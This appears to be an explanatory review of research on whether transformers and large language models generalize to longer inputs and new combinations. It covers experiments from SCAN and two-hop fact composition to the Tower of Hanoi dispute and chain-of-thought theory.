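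Ordinary two-layer transformers trained on random 20-node graphs were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. They got almost none completely right when the graphs were made of two separate ten-node chains, or of two groups of ten nodes in which every node is linked to every other. These graphs were no larger than the training graphs, and the longest distance in them was nine, which two layers can handle.

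The likely cause is a heuristic that counts each node's edges and predicts a connection if both nodes have many. This often works on random graphs, where well-connected nodes usually belong to the same large group. It fails on two separate groups, because all their nodes have many edges.

Training on graphs with a diameter above 3^L pushes the network toward this heuristic. The multiplication method cannot connect the most distant nodes in these graphs, so the network can reduce its error on them only by using the edge counts. Disconnected graphs push the network away from the heuristic, because it predicts connections in them that do not exist. The researchers proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the balance between these effects determines which method the network learns.

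The researchers therefore removed the graphs that were too difficult. An ordinary two-layer transformer trained only on graphs of diameter nine or less could handle the separate chains, and it also did better on the two fully linked groups. In the simplified one-layer network, where they could measure what share of the weights served each method, almost all the weights now served the multiplication method.

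Making the training graphs too easy did not work either. One-layer networks, which have a limit of three steps, did best when the training graphs had diameters of up to three. When the maximum diameter was two, they learned to connect nodes up to two steps apart but failed at three. When it was four, they had trouble learning the algorithm at all.

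## Commands and facts combined in ways not seen in training

Most of the tests described so far used longer or larger inputs. To test new combinations of familiar parts, researchers remove every example of certain combinations from the training data but keep each part in other examples. A network that has learned the general rule has what it needs to handle the missing combinations, unlike one that has only learned how particular parts go together.

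### Commands with one verb held out

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, designed the SCAN commands mentioned earlier for such tests. The dataset has 13 words, six actions and a few rules for translating words into actions. The command "jump twice and walk" works out as follows:

1. "Jump" means the action JUMP, and "walk" means WALK.
2. "Twice" repeats the actions of the phrase before it, so "jump twice" gives JUMP JUMP.
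3. "And" puts the second phrase's actions after the first's, which gives JUMP JUMP WALK.

Other words add turns. "Jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times, so three words produce eight actions. A command is either a single phrase, such as "jump twice", or two phrases joined by "and" or "after". There are 102 possible phrases, which gives 102 + 2 × 102², or 20,910, commands.

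Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, five times each. The table gives the exact-match accuracy of the best version in each test.

| Commands held out of training | Accuracy on them |
|---|---|
| A random fifth | 99.8% |
| All with more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| All that combine "turn left" with other words | 90.3% |
| All that combine "jump" with other words | 1.2% |

On the random test, a network trained on only 4% of the commands reached about 93% accuracy, because nearly every test command joined two phrases that the network had already learned.

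The results for "turn left" and "jump" differ because the action for turning left also occurs in the translations of "walk left" and many other commands, so it appeared in training in all kinds of sequences. JUMP occurred only as the complete answer to a one-word command. Even networks that did well with "turn left" made odd errors. One correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

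Lake and Baroni concluded that these networks can "mix and match" familiar pieces but cannot extract systematic rules from the training data. They also considered the objection that nothing in the training data shows that jumping is the same sort of action as walking, so a rule that "jump" always stands alone fits the examples equally well. To test this, they added some combined commands with "jump" to the training data. Accuracy on the rest rose to 38.3% with eight such commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32. SCAN's rules allow 7,706 combined commands with "jump", so 32 is only 0.4% of them. Lake and Baroni took the gradual rise as a sign that the network was not applying an all-or-nothing rule. But the rise also shows that the original accuracy of 1.2% was partly due to ambiguous training data.

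In a follow-up, *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) tested new arrangements of well-practised words, such as "jump around right". According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they found considerably more evidence of systematic generalization but still concluded that the networks do not learn compositionally. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct reply to the original paper, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalization.

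### Learning when to stop

In the length test, the best score rose from 20.8% to 60.2% when Lake and Baroni gave the network the number of actions to write. Without that number, the networks had to end each answer by writing a special symbol, which they often wrote too early.

In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020), Newman, Hewitt and colleagues showed that learning to write the end symbol can also make the rest of the answer less accurate. They trained LSTMs on SCAN with and without end symbols and gave both the correct answer length during testing. The networks trained with end symbols got 18% of the longer commands right, compared with 61% for those trained without them. The difference was much smaller for transformers, which got 53% right with end symbols and 58% without.

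The LSTMs' internal states suggest why. In networks trained with an end symbol, the state stopped changing much once that symbol became the most likely next one. If the experimenters made these networks continue, they tended to repeat their last action or write unrelated ones. In a second task, the networks had to close brackets of two types in the right order. Those trained with end symbols also tracked their position in the string, which doesn't affect which bracket to close. On strings ten times longer than in training, they scored between 60% and 68%, compared with 86% to 98% for those trained without end symbols. In translation from German to English, leaving out the end symbol made no consistent difference.

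The SCAN length test also contains a hidden test of new combinations. "Walk around left thrice" takes 24 actions, and training commands take at most 22, so the training set has no phrase of this form with "walk", "run", "look" or "jump". Newman and colleagues point out that about 80% of the test commands contain such a phrase. A network that could handle the length but could not combine "around" with "thrice" would therefore score about 20%.

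### Different settings, different verdicts

Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, suspected that transformers had failed such tests partly because researchers had copied their settings from machine translation. They replaced absolute positions with relative ones and, in some versions, used the same weights in every layer. When the SCAN training set included commands of up to 26 actions, and therefore some examples of the missing phrases, the version with both changes got every longer command right, while a standard transformer got about 30% right. With the original limit of 22 actions, the version with both changes scored 20%, as one would expect if the missing phrases were still a problem but length no longer was.

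In a second dataset, COGS, the model must translate English sentences into logical formulas that represent their meaning. Its creators reported 35% accuracy for transformers on new combinations. They used early stopping, a common practice in which training ends when performance on familiar kinds of sentences no longer improves. Csordás and colleagues turned this off in the original code, and accuracy rose to 65%. Further changes to the settings raised it to 81%. The original setup was also so unstable that changing the random seed from 1 to 2 reduced accuracy to 2.5%.

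Versions of the network with different settings all scored about 100% on familiar kinds of sentences, so researchers could not use those scores to tell which settings worked better on new combinations. But if they choose settings by results on the test's new combinations, they risk tailoring the network to the test. Csordás and colleagues therefore recommend choosing settings with a separate set of new combinations.

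Better settings did not help on every dataset. In the hardest tests from CFQ, a dataset of questions to translate into database queries, the combinations in training and test are as different as possible. Average accuracy on these tests was 20%, compared with 19% in earlier work.

### Training for composition

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, trained a standard transformer directly on combining new words. In ordinary training, "jump" always means JUMP, and the network can store that meaning in its weights. Lake and Baroni instead changed the meanings of words from one training episode to the next. Each episode's input contains examples and a question. The examples might show what "skip" means on its own and how "jump twice" works, and the question might be "skip twice". The network has to get the meaning of "skip" from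 the examples.

The episodes for SCAN were created by swapping the meanings of words. A transformer trained on these episodes reached 99.78% accuracy on combined commands with "jump", while the same transformer with ordinary training reached 0.73%. In two other tests of new word combinations, training on episodes gave over 99.9% accuracy, while ordinary training gave about 49% in one and 0% in the other.

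In a test with a small invented language, 25 people gave the answer required by the rules 80.7% of the time, and the network did so 82.4% of the time. The network's training had deliberately included the kinds of errors people make.

These results could come from a general rule or from wider training coverage, and both explanations have some support. Fixed meanings for particular words would be useless in this training, so the network must have learned a procedure that works with whatever meaning the examples give a word. This is much of what Lake and Baroni found missing in 2017. But the network has also practised combining a word that it has only seen alone. If the swaps sometimes made "walk" mean JUMP, it has also practised writing JUMP JUMP, which was absent from training in the original test.

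Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, and other tests support this. The network got every command wrong in the SCAN length test, and every sentence wrong in three COGS tests of new sentence structures. It had learned a rule that worked for new words but not for new lengths or structures, so for SCAN as a whole it had a heuristic that covered many cases. In the invented language, however, where the training episodes were more varied, it got 77.8% of answers right when those answers were longer than the ones in the examples.

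### Two facts in a row

Networks also have to combine facts stored in their weights. A network that has learned "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" should be able to complete "Barack's wife was born in". *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) tested whether transformers can do this without writing out intermediate steps.

One experiment used 2,000 made-up entities with 20 facts each. In training, the network saw all 40,000 facts individually, along with many two-step combinations of facts from a 95% subset. One test used new combinations of facts from that subset, and the other used combinations of the remaining 5%, which the network had only seen individually.

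After about 14,000 training steps, the eight-layer transformer had memorised the training examples but got at most 9.2% of the first test right. After about 50 times as much training, it got nearly all of that test right. It scored zero on the second test even after two million steps, and neither more data of the same kind nor a larger network changed this.

The late success on the first test probably came from a solution that stores fewer entries than memorisation. In one experiment, the training set contained 273,600 two-step combinations. Memorising them along with the individual facts takes 313,600 entries, while a network that looks up two facts in a row needs at most two copies of each fact, or 80,000 entries. Training that favours small weights gradually pushes the network toward looking up the facts.

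Wang and colleagues traced this solution by converting the network's internal values into answers at each layer, and by replacing some of these values to see whether the final answer changed. For the example above, it works like this:

1. The lower layers, up to the fifth, look up Barack's wife and record "Michelle". They also pass on the second relation, "born in".
2. The upper layers look up when Michelle was born and give the answer.

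Each layer has its own weights, so the upper layers cannot use a fact stored in the lower ones and need their own copy of "Michelle was born in 1964". Training encourages the network to store this copy only if the fact serves as the second step in some training example, and the facts in the second test never did. Wang and colleagues confirmed that the network still found the right intermediate entity in that test. It failed because the upper layers did not contain the second fact.

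A comparison task supports this explanation. To say which of two people is older, the network can look up both ages at the same time in the same lower layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact. The same type of transformer succeeded at this task even with facts that it had seen only individually in training. In the two-step task, the network could apply the rule only to facts that training had stored in the right layers, although the first test alone would have suggested that it had learned the general rule.

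### Repeating the same layers

If the layers share their weights, one copy of a fact can serve both steps. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, tested this on the same kind of two-step task with looped transformers, which pass their input through the same block of layers several times. With one pass through a four-layer block, the network never learned to combine facts it had only seen individually. It learned to do so after about 7,000 runs through the training data with two passes, and after about 2,000 with four. An ordinary eight-layer transformer does as much computation as two passes but still scored zero, so the improvement came from sharing weights rather than from the extra computation.

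Looped transformers can also make more passes in testing than in training, so the number of layers no longer limits how many facts they can look up in sequence. Kohli and colleagues trained looped networks on chains of facts, lengthening the chains by one step whenever accuracy reached 95%. They also trained some of the networks on chains of at most 12 steps, so that all had the same data.

| Passes in training | Longest chain in training | Longest chain solved with more passes |
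|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 steps | 17 steps |
| 8 | 16 steps | 24 steps |
| 6 | 12 steps | 14 steps |
| 8 | 12 steps | 19 steps |

When the networks ran only as many passes as in training, they had trouble with chains longer than those in training. This failure was therefore partly due to a lack of computation, which the experimenters could supply by running more passes. Ordinary transformers with up to 24 layers did not get beyond their training range.

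The course of training also suggests a shared rule. One network needed over 1.3 million training steps to master chains of up to four facts, but then quickly learned chains of up to 19.

Additional passes eventually hurt performance, an effect Kohli and colleagues call overthinking. The margin between the network's scores for the right answer and the strongest wrong answer grows with each pass, peaks and then declines. The peak is lower for longer chains, which leaves less room for error.

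### Why the looped networks break down

In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) examined two kinds of looped transformer trained on chains of up to 11 steps. One follows the design of Kohli and colleagues. The other makes one pass for each input token and adds the original input again at every pass.

In the second kind, one position holds the current entity while attention moves along the list of relations, one per pass. To test this, Liang and colleagues replaced the current entity with one from another example. At the 14th step, beyond the training range, the network applied the next relation to the new entity about 95% of the time. This is much better evidence of a step-by-step procedure than a correct final answer is.

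The procedure broke down on inputs of 30 tokens, where the network got 5.5% of steps 12 to 19 right. Liang and colleagues then ran the network on just the first 20 tokens of the same inputs and copied its record of the current entity into the longer run. Accuracy on those steps rose to 83.6%. The relations were the same in both runs, so the longer input must have corrupted the record. An internal signal that marks a relation as not yet used also fell to about a third of its normal strength by the 23rd relation.

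Neither kind of network reliably recovered from its mistakes. Like the LSTM whose count drifted slightly, these networks had learned a procedure that could in principle continue, but the values it used deteriorated. If this deterioration makes errors more likely at later steps, accuracy will fall faster with length than it would at a constant error rate.

### Long chains that depend only on their last steps

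Kohli and colleagues had earlier found that some looped networks trained on chains of up to 40 steps did well even at 80, which looked like a much greater success. But when the researchers replaced internal values in a 60-step example with values from another example, mainly the last few relations affected the answer.

The cause was how they had built the dataset. Different entities could lead to the same one through the same relation, just as many people share a birthplace. Paths can therefore merge at each step, and after many steps the last few relations almost determine the answer, whatever the starting point. Longer chains could not expose a heuristic that uses only those last relations. Kohli and colleagues rebuilt the dataset so that no relation leads from two different entities to the same one. The results in the table above come from the new version, in which the answer depends on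 the whole chain.

Liang and colleagues found a similar effect in arithmetic. The network received a starting number and a list of multipliers x, and had to apply this rule once for each multiplier:

new number = remainder of (old number × x + 1) divided by m

Suppose m is 50 and two multipliers in a row are 10. Starting from 3, the results are 31 and 11. Starting from 7, they are 21 and 11. Every other starting number also leads to 11, so nothing before these two multipliers affects the final result. If all multipliers from 0 to 49 are equally common, nothing before the last 20 multipliers affects the final result in about 94% of lists. When m is prime, only a multiplier of zero can remove the effect of everything before it.

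Liang and colleagues tested five composite values of m and three primes. The network that makes one pass per token extrapolated for all five composites but for only one prime, 11. The other kind of network failed on all three primes. With m = 50, networks solved longer problems correctly even when the researchers could hardly find the earlier intermediate results inside the networks. Good scores for composite m are therefore weaker evidence that a network follows a step-by-step procedure than good scores for prime m.

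### More data or more varied data

Some recent results suggest that more data alone does not teach networks to combine what they know. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) tested image recognition with some combinations of visual concepts held out of training. Accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on the unseen combinations, and adding more images of the familiar combinations was not enough to fix this. Kohli and colleagues also cite a 2024 study in which Balesni and colleagues taught existing language models new facts. The models could combine two of these facts only if both appeared in the same training document or in the question itself.

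In the image study, networks did combine concepts correctly when the training data were varied enough. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved when the researchers included more kinds of concepts without adding images, and also when they included more of the possible combinations. According to Kohli and colleagues, Yao and colleagues found in 2025 that ordinary transformers can learn chains of several facts. However, the data needed grew exponentially with the number of steps, though training on easier chains first partly solved this. The number of layers also had to grow in proportion to the number of steps.

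More varied training rules out some heuristics, but it also leaves fewer new combinations to test, and these resemble the familiar ones more closely. A network that hasn't learned the general rule is therefore more likely to pass. One way to keep the test hard is to keep certain facts out of one role throughout training, instead of holding out random combinations. Wang and colleagues did this with facts that never served as the second step, and their networks failed the test however many other combinations they had seen.

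## Large language models on longer puzzles and calculations

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the training data themselves, so they knew which test inputs lay outside its range. Large language models learn from enormous text collections that their makers rarely publish. Someone who asks a model to multiply two nine-digit numbers usually can't tell how long the multiplication problems in its training data were, or whether they included this one. The model can also write out intermediate steps, and many models can run programs, so the answer may come from a much longer calculation than the network performs for a single token.

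### Multiplication

Anil and colleagues (2022) studied whether language models extrapolate to longer problems. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers* (2026), Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues list that work among many studies in which accuracy dropped sharply as the written steps grew longer. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues tested models on multiplication and other multi-step problems. They argued that the models matched parts of each problem with patterns from training instead of working through it systematically, and that errors would compound until the models failed on long problems.

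Multiplication is harder than addition because each digit of the answer depends on more of the input. Multiplying two five-digit numbers takes 25 single-digit products, and the middle column alone adds up five of them plus a carry. A model that has to answer immediately must do much of this before it writes anything. UChicago News' *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* describes models with 2 to 12 layers that, after standard training, got less than 1% of four-digit products right. The researchers found that training got stuck because the models had no way to store intermediate results and retrieve them for later digits.

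The large commercial models do better. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that, without written steps, most models get over 90% of three-digit products right, but five-digit products were still too hard for the leading models.

Without the restriction, the numbers can be much longer. *LLM Mental Math*, an informal comparison of 67 models, tests each model five times on each of seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right. They did far better than the models Dziri and colleagues tested, but their scores are weak evidence of a general procedure. The longest product may well appear in the training data, because its digits are in order. A model that was right only 55% of the time on a product would still get all five attempts right about one time in twenty. It is also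 impossible to tell from a correct product whether the model worked it out in written steps or ran a program.

Changing the number base makes memorised answers less useful. In base 7, the procedure for multiplying is the same, but 5 × 3 is written 21 (two sevens and one). *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) reports that R1-7B, a small model, solved no four-digit multiplications in base 7 on its first attempt. With 32 attempts at each, it solved 26% at least once. On eight-digit multiplications, several models solved no more problems after 8 to 16 attempts. If every failure were a random error, the models would keep solving more problems with further attempts, so they probably got some products wrong consistently.

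### The Tower of Hanoi

A dispute in 2025 centered on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. The puzzle has three pegs and n disks of different sizes, which start stacked on the first peg with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

The general algorithm is short. Move the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, then move the n − 1 disks on top of it. If M(n) is the number of moves, then

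M(n) = 2 M(n − 1) + 1, with M(1) = 1

which gives M(n) = 2^n − 1. With three disks, numbered from the smallest, the player moves disks 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1. The binary form of the move's number also determines which disk to move. Move 6 is 110 in binary, and its last 1 is in the second place from the right, so the player moves disk 2.

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) gave this puzzle and three others to models that write out their reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. In Checker Jumping, two rows of pieces must swap places. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks. The researchers collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size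 and used a simulator to check every move.

In all four puzzles, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks. Near that point the models also began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their length limit. Including the algorithm in the question did not help. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple concluded that such models fail to develop problem-solving abilities that generalise.

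### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the experiments showed practical limits rather than failures of reasoning. (The language model Claude Opus wrote most of the reply.) Lawsen estimated that each move takes about ten tokens to write. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, including their reasoning.

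| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list of moves |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |

With 13 or more disks, no model could have written a complete answer, whatever it had learned. River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three have no solution, yet every answer to them counted as a failure.

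Lawsen then asked several models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. They succeeded nearly every time, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable statistics. Lawsen also conceded that most models had failed before nine disks, far below the output limit, and suggested that they had stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write. One model had cut its list short, writing that the pattern continues.

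### Which points survived

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the puzzles with more than 12 disks or with six or more pairs. Lawsen's objections to those cases were therefore correct, but they do not explain the failures at eight disks, where the list of moves takes only 4% of the limit.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether output length explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still failed often with about eight or more disks, even though each answer was short. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves back and forth without solving the puzzle.

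On River Crossing, the replication got the opposite result. When tested only on solvable puzzles, the model reliably handled 100 pairs with a boat for four. The solution is long but simple. One pair stays with the boat and takes the others across one pair at a time, which requires 2N − 3 crossings for N pairs, or 197 for 100 pairs. Complete pairs always travel together, so the rule about agents is never broken. The model had most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. It had little trouble with a boat for two, whereas most models in the original study had failed with that boat from three pairs on. The length of a solution is therefore a poor measure of difficulty, as Lawsen had also argued.

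Shojaee and colleagues defended their result by looking at where the first mistake occurred. With eight disks it was typically around move 40 of 255, and with ten disks within the first 100 or so of 1,023. This rules out the output limit as the cause, but not a correct procedure with occasional slips. A model with a 1% chance of error per move would make its first mistake at move 100 on average and complete all 255 moves only 8% of the time. But it would also fail about a quarter of the puzzles with five disks, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of those, so its error rate cannot have been the same throughout.

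In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins by moving the top ten to the third peg, so its first 1,023 moves are exactly the solution for ten. A general algorithm would have produced the same opening both times. If the difference isn't chance, the larger number of disks in the question must have affected how the model carried out the same moves.

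Random choice of tokens was not the main cause of the failures either. Models usually draw each token at random from the likely ones. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek-R1 always choose the most likely token, it never solved the eight-disk puzzle, which it had solved in 18% of attempts with random choice.

Lawsen's suggestion that models stop too early has partly held up. *Lost in Context* (Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on puzzles with up to 12 disks and separated wrong solutions from answers that abandoned the task for lack of room. Abandoned tasks made up 73% of the failures of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66% of those of DeepSeek-R1, the two models at the centre of the dispute. The share was 11% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Further training on solutions without remarks about lack of room more than halved the frequency of such remarks.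 But abandoning a puzzle doesn't show that the model would have solved it, and four of the six models failed mostly by making wrong moves.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) also found that supplying the algorithm did not prevent failure. The disks had random labels, so that a memorised list of moves would be useless, and the question included the binary rule for choosing which disk to move. Accuracy still collapsed when the model had to write many moves. Since the model did not have to discover the procedure, the difficulty was in carrying it out.

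### Newer models on the same puzzles

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) extended the experiment to nine puzzles and newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles and dropped suddenly on larger ones, often by more than 50%. OpenAI and Google have released much stronger models since these results came out in April 2026, so the sizes at which accuracy dropped may not apply to current models.

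Utsho and colleagues interpreted the sudden drops in accuracy as a sign of heuristics, because they expected a model with a real algorithm to get worse gradually and one with heuristics to fail abruptly. This inference fails on the Tower of Hanoi because each extra disk doubles the number of moves. A model that followed the right algorithm with 99.9% accuracy per move would solve 77% of puzzles with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with 12. How abruptly accuracy falls therefore can't show which kind of model it is, though the position and type of its mistakes sometimes can.

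### New maps and longer paths

Researchers need to control a model's training to find out which part of it caused a failure. *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving* (Tong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this for the task of finding the shortest path on a map. The study separately varied whether the map was new and whether the path was longer than those in training.

The models did well on new maps but consistently failed on longer paths, which the researchers attribute to instability when the model has to apply its procedure repeatedly. A test on new maps alone would have suggested that the models had learned a general method. The range of the training data limited how far the models could generalize. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, made training more stable but did not extend that limit. More computation at test time raised scores, but the models still failed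 on longer paths.

### What pretraining changes

Language models are pretrained on far more varied text than the small transformers in the earlier experiments, which might remove the limits that theory predicts for small transformers. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, tested this with Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models on two simple tasks, copying a string and looking something up in it.

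In the string 7 k 3 k 9, the first k is followed by 3 and the last by 9. According to the C-RASP theory, a transformer can learn to find the first occurrence of a symbol in strings of any length, because it can compute at each token whether the same symbol has appeared before. Finding the last occurrence is harder because the computation at each token draws only on earlier tokens, so it can't determine whether the symbol will appear again. The theory also predicts that transformers will succeed at copying strings without repeated symbols but fail on strings with repeats.

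On strings of up to 50 symbols, the pretrained models did not follow these predictions. They copied strings with repeats almost perfectly but did badly at finding the first occurrence. They were also better at finding the symbol after a given one than the symbol before it, although the two tasks are equally hard according to the theory. Pretraining had apparently strengthened the skills needed for ordinary text. After further training on the lookup tasks, the difference between "after" and "before" disappeared wherever the theory guarantees generalisation.

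The predicted weakness did appear in longer texts. Veitsman and colleagues had the models copy paragraphs of meaningless Latin-like text, each about 500 tokens long. Most mistakes began after a token that was followed by something different elsewhere in the paragraph, so the model had to know its exact place to continue correctly. The same models copied passages from recent scientific papers perfectly, presumably because the meaning helped them choose the next word. Pretraining had shifted the failures to longer and less natural inputs, so a test on short strings would miss them.

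### Short steps in a long text

Writing out the steps replaces one long calculation with many short ones. Kraus and colleagues illustrate this with parity, which no C-RASP program can compute directly. For the input 1101, the model writes E, O, E, O (for even and odd) and stops once it has written one more letter than there are 1s in the input. The last letter, O, is the answer. Each step only requires comparing two counts and checking the previous letter, which a C-RASP program can do at any length.

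In theory, a transformer can carry out any computation if it writes out enough steps, but this only means that suitable weights exist. Kraus and colleagues studied what a transformer can learn from short examples and still do correctly on longer ones. They proved that, with a fixed set of symbols, written steps that a C-RASP program can produce can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, however large the input. On any harder problem, the idealised learner described earlier must fail at some longer lengths, even with written steps.

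The obstacle is finding the right place in the text. A long calculation keeps changing stored values, so the model again has to find the last occurrence of an item to get its current value. It also has to copy parts of its earlier work, where the same symbols keep recurring.

Kraus and colleagues found a way of writing the steps that avoids both problems. Each storage place gets a unique label, or signpost, and the model records each change of value, not just the new value. Suppose a place starts at 0 and the record reads "0 to 1", "1 to 0", "0 to 1". The value has changed to 1 twice and away from 1 once, so it must now be 1. It can't be 0, because the two changes away from 0 cancel the starting value and the one change back. The model can therefore find the current value by counting, without knowing which entry came last. Kraus and colleagues proved that with this format the idealised learner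 can learn any computation at all lengths, provided the number of available signposts grows with the problem.

In one set of experiments, transformers trained from scratch that wrote out their steps did not extrapolate to longer problems on parity, nested true-or-false formulas or shuffles. Adding signposts and recording changes improved the results. These techniques also helped existing language models, for example when comments in a computer program recorded how each variable had changed.

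*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves what solution gradient descent finds when it trains a one-layer transformer with no positional encoding. Each problem is a chain of equations. For example, on a clock with six hours, a = 3, b = a + 2 and c = b + 5 give b = 5 and c = 4. At every step, the network has to find the latest result and the next equation.

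How far the network extrapolates depends on the kind of operation. On the clock, exactly one rotation leads from 3 to 5, and the network learns to focus its attention sharply on the right two equations. After training on short chains, it can solve chains of up to about d^c steps, where d is the greatest length possible in this setting and c is a constant between 0 and 1. With five objects, 24 different shuffles send the second object to the fifth place. Some attention then stays on other equations, and the network extrapolates only to a fixed multiple of the training length.

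A network can extend that limit by training on its own solutions. If it solves chains twice as long as those in its training data, it can train on those solutions and then double the length again, reaching d after a number of rounds proportional to log d. By then, the training data includes long chains, so the final success is no longer extrapolation from short examples, even though the network produced the longer answers itself.

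Written steps can also make results worse. In *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan trained existing language models to judge whether statements in logic are true. Some models learned to write a proof first, and others to answer immediately. All were trained on statements with shorter proofs and tested on statements with longer ones.

Writing proofs helped when the statements were very varied and their proofs fairly short, but hurt when the statements were alike and the proofs long. The most extreme case was the pigeonhole principle, which says that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Its proofs can grow exponentially, and models that answered immediately beat those that wrote proofs by up to 50 percentage points. The proof-writing models gave fewer wrong verdicts but often never finished. The direct models' higher score isn't evidence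 that they had a method of proof, because there were only two possible answers. Even the proof-writing models sometimes reached a correct verdict after an invalid proof.

### The network or the whole system

When a language model solves a problem in written steps, the network computes every step. The only thing added to the network is the loop that feeds each token back as input, which language models use to generate all their text. Success is therefore evidence about the network, though not about what it can do in a single pass.

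In some experiments, other software does part of the work. In one setup in *LEAD* (2026), which uses the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the model receives only the current position and returns one move and the next position. It never has to find its place in a long record, much as each call of the 2017 recursive networks began with a blank state. A complete solution would be good evidence that the model can apply the rule for a single move, but not that it can keep track of a thousand moves.

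Having a model write a program separates the algorithm from its execution even further. When a model writes the recursive solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, an ordinary computer makes the 32,767 moves. Shojaee and colleagues object that such solutions are probably in the training data and that using a tool does not demonstrate understanding. The first objection is a good reason not to treat the program as the model's discovery. But a reader can prove by induction that the program works for every number of disks, which no test score could establish. The model and computer together then have a general algorithm for the puzzle, whether or not the network could carry it out unaided.

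Even without such programs, the surrounding software can change a test's result. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules players must work out. In one game, no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed the record as it grew. These two settings tripled OpenAI's scores on the benchmark. Anyone who saw only the lower scores would have underestimated the network, but another user of the same network may not have the software that produced the higher ones.
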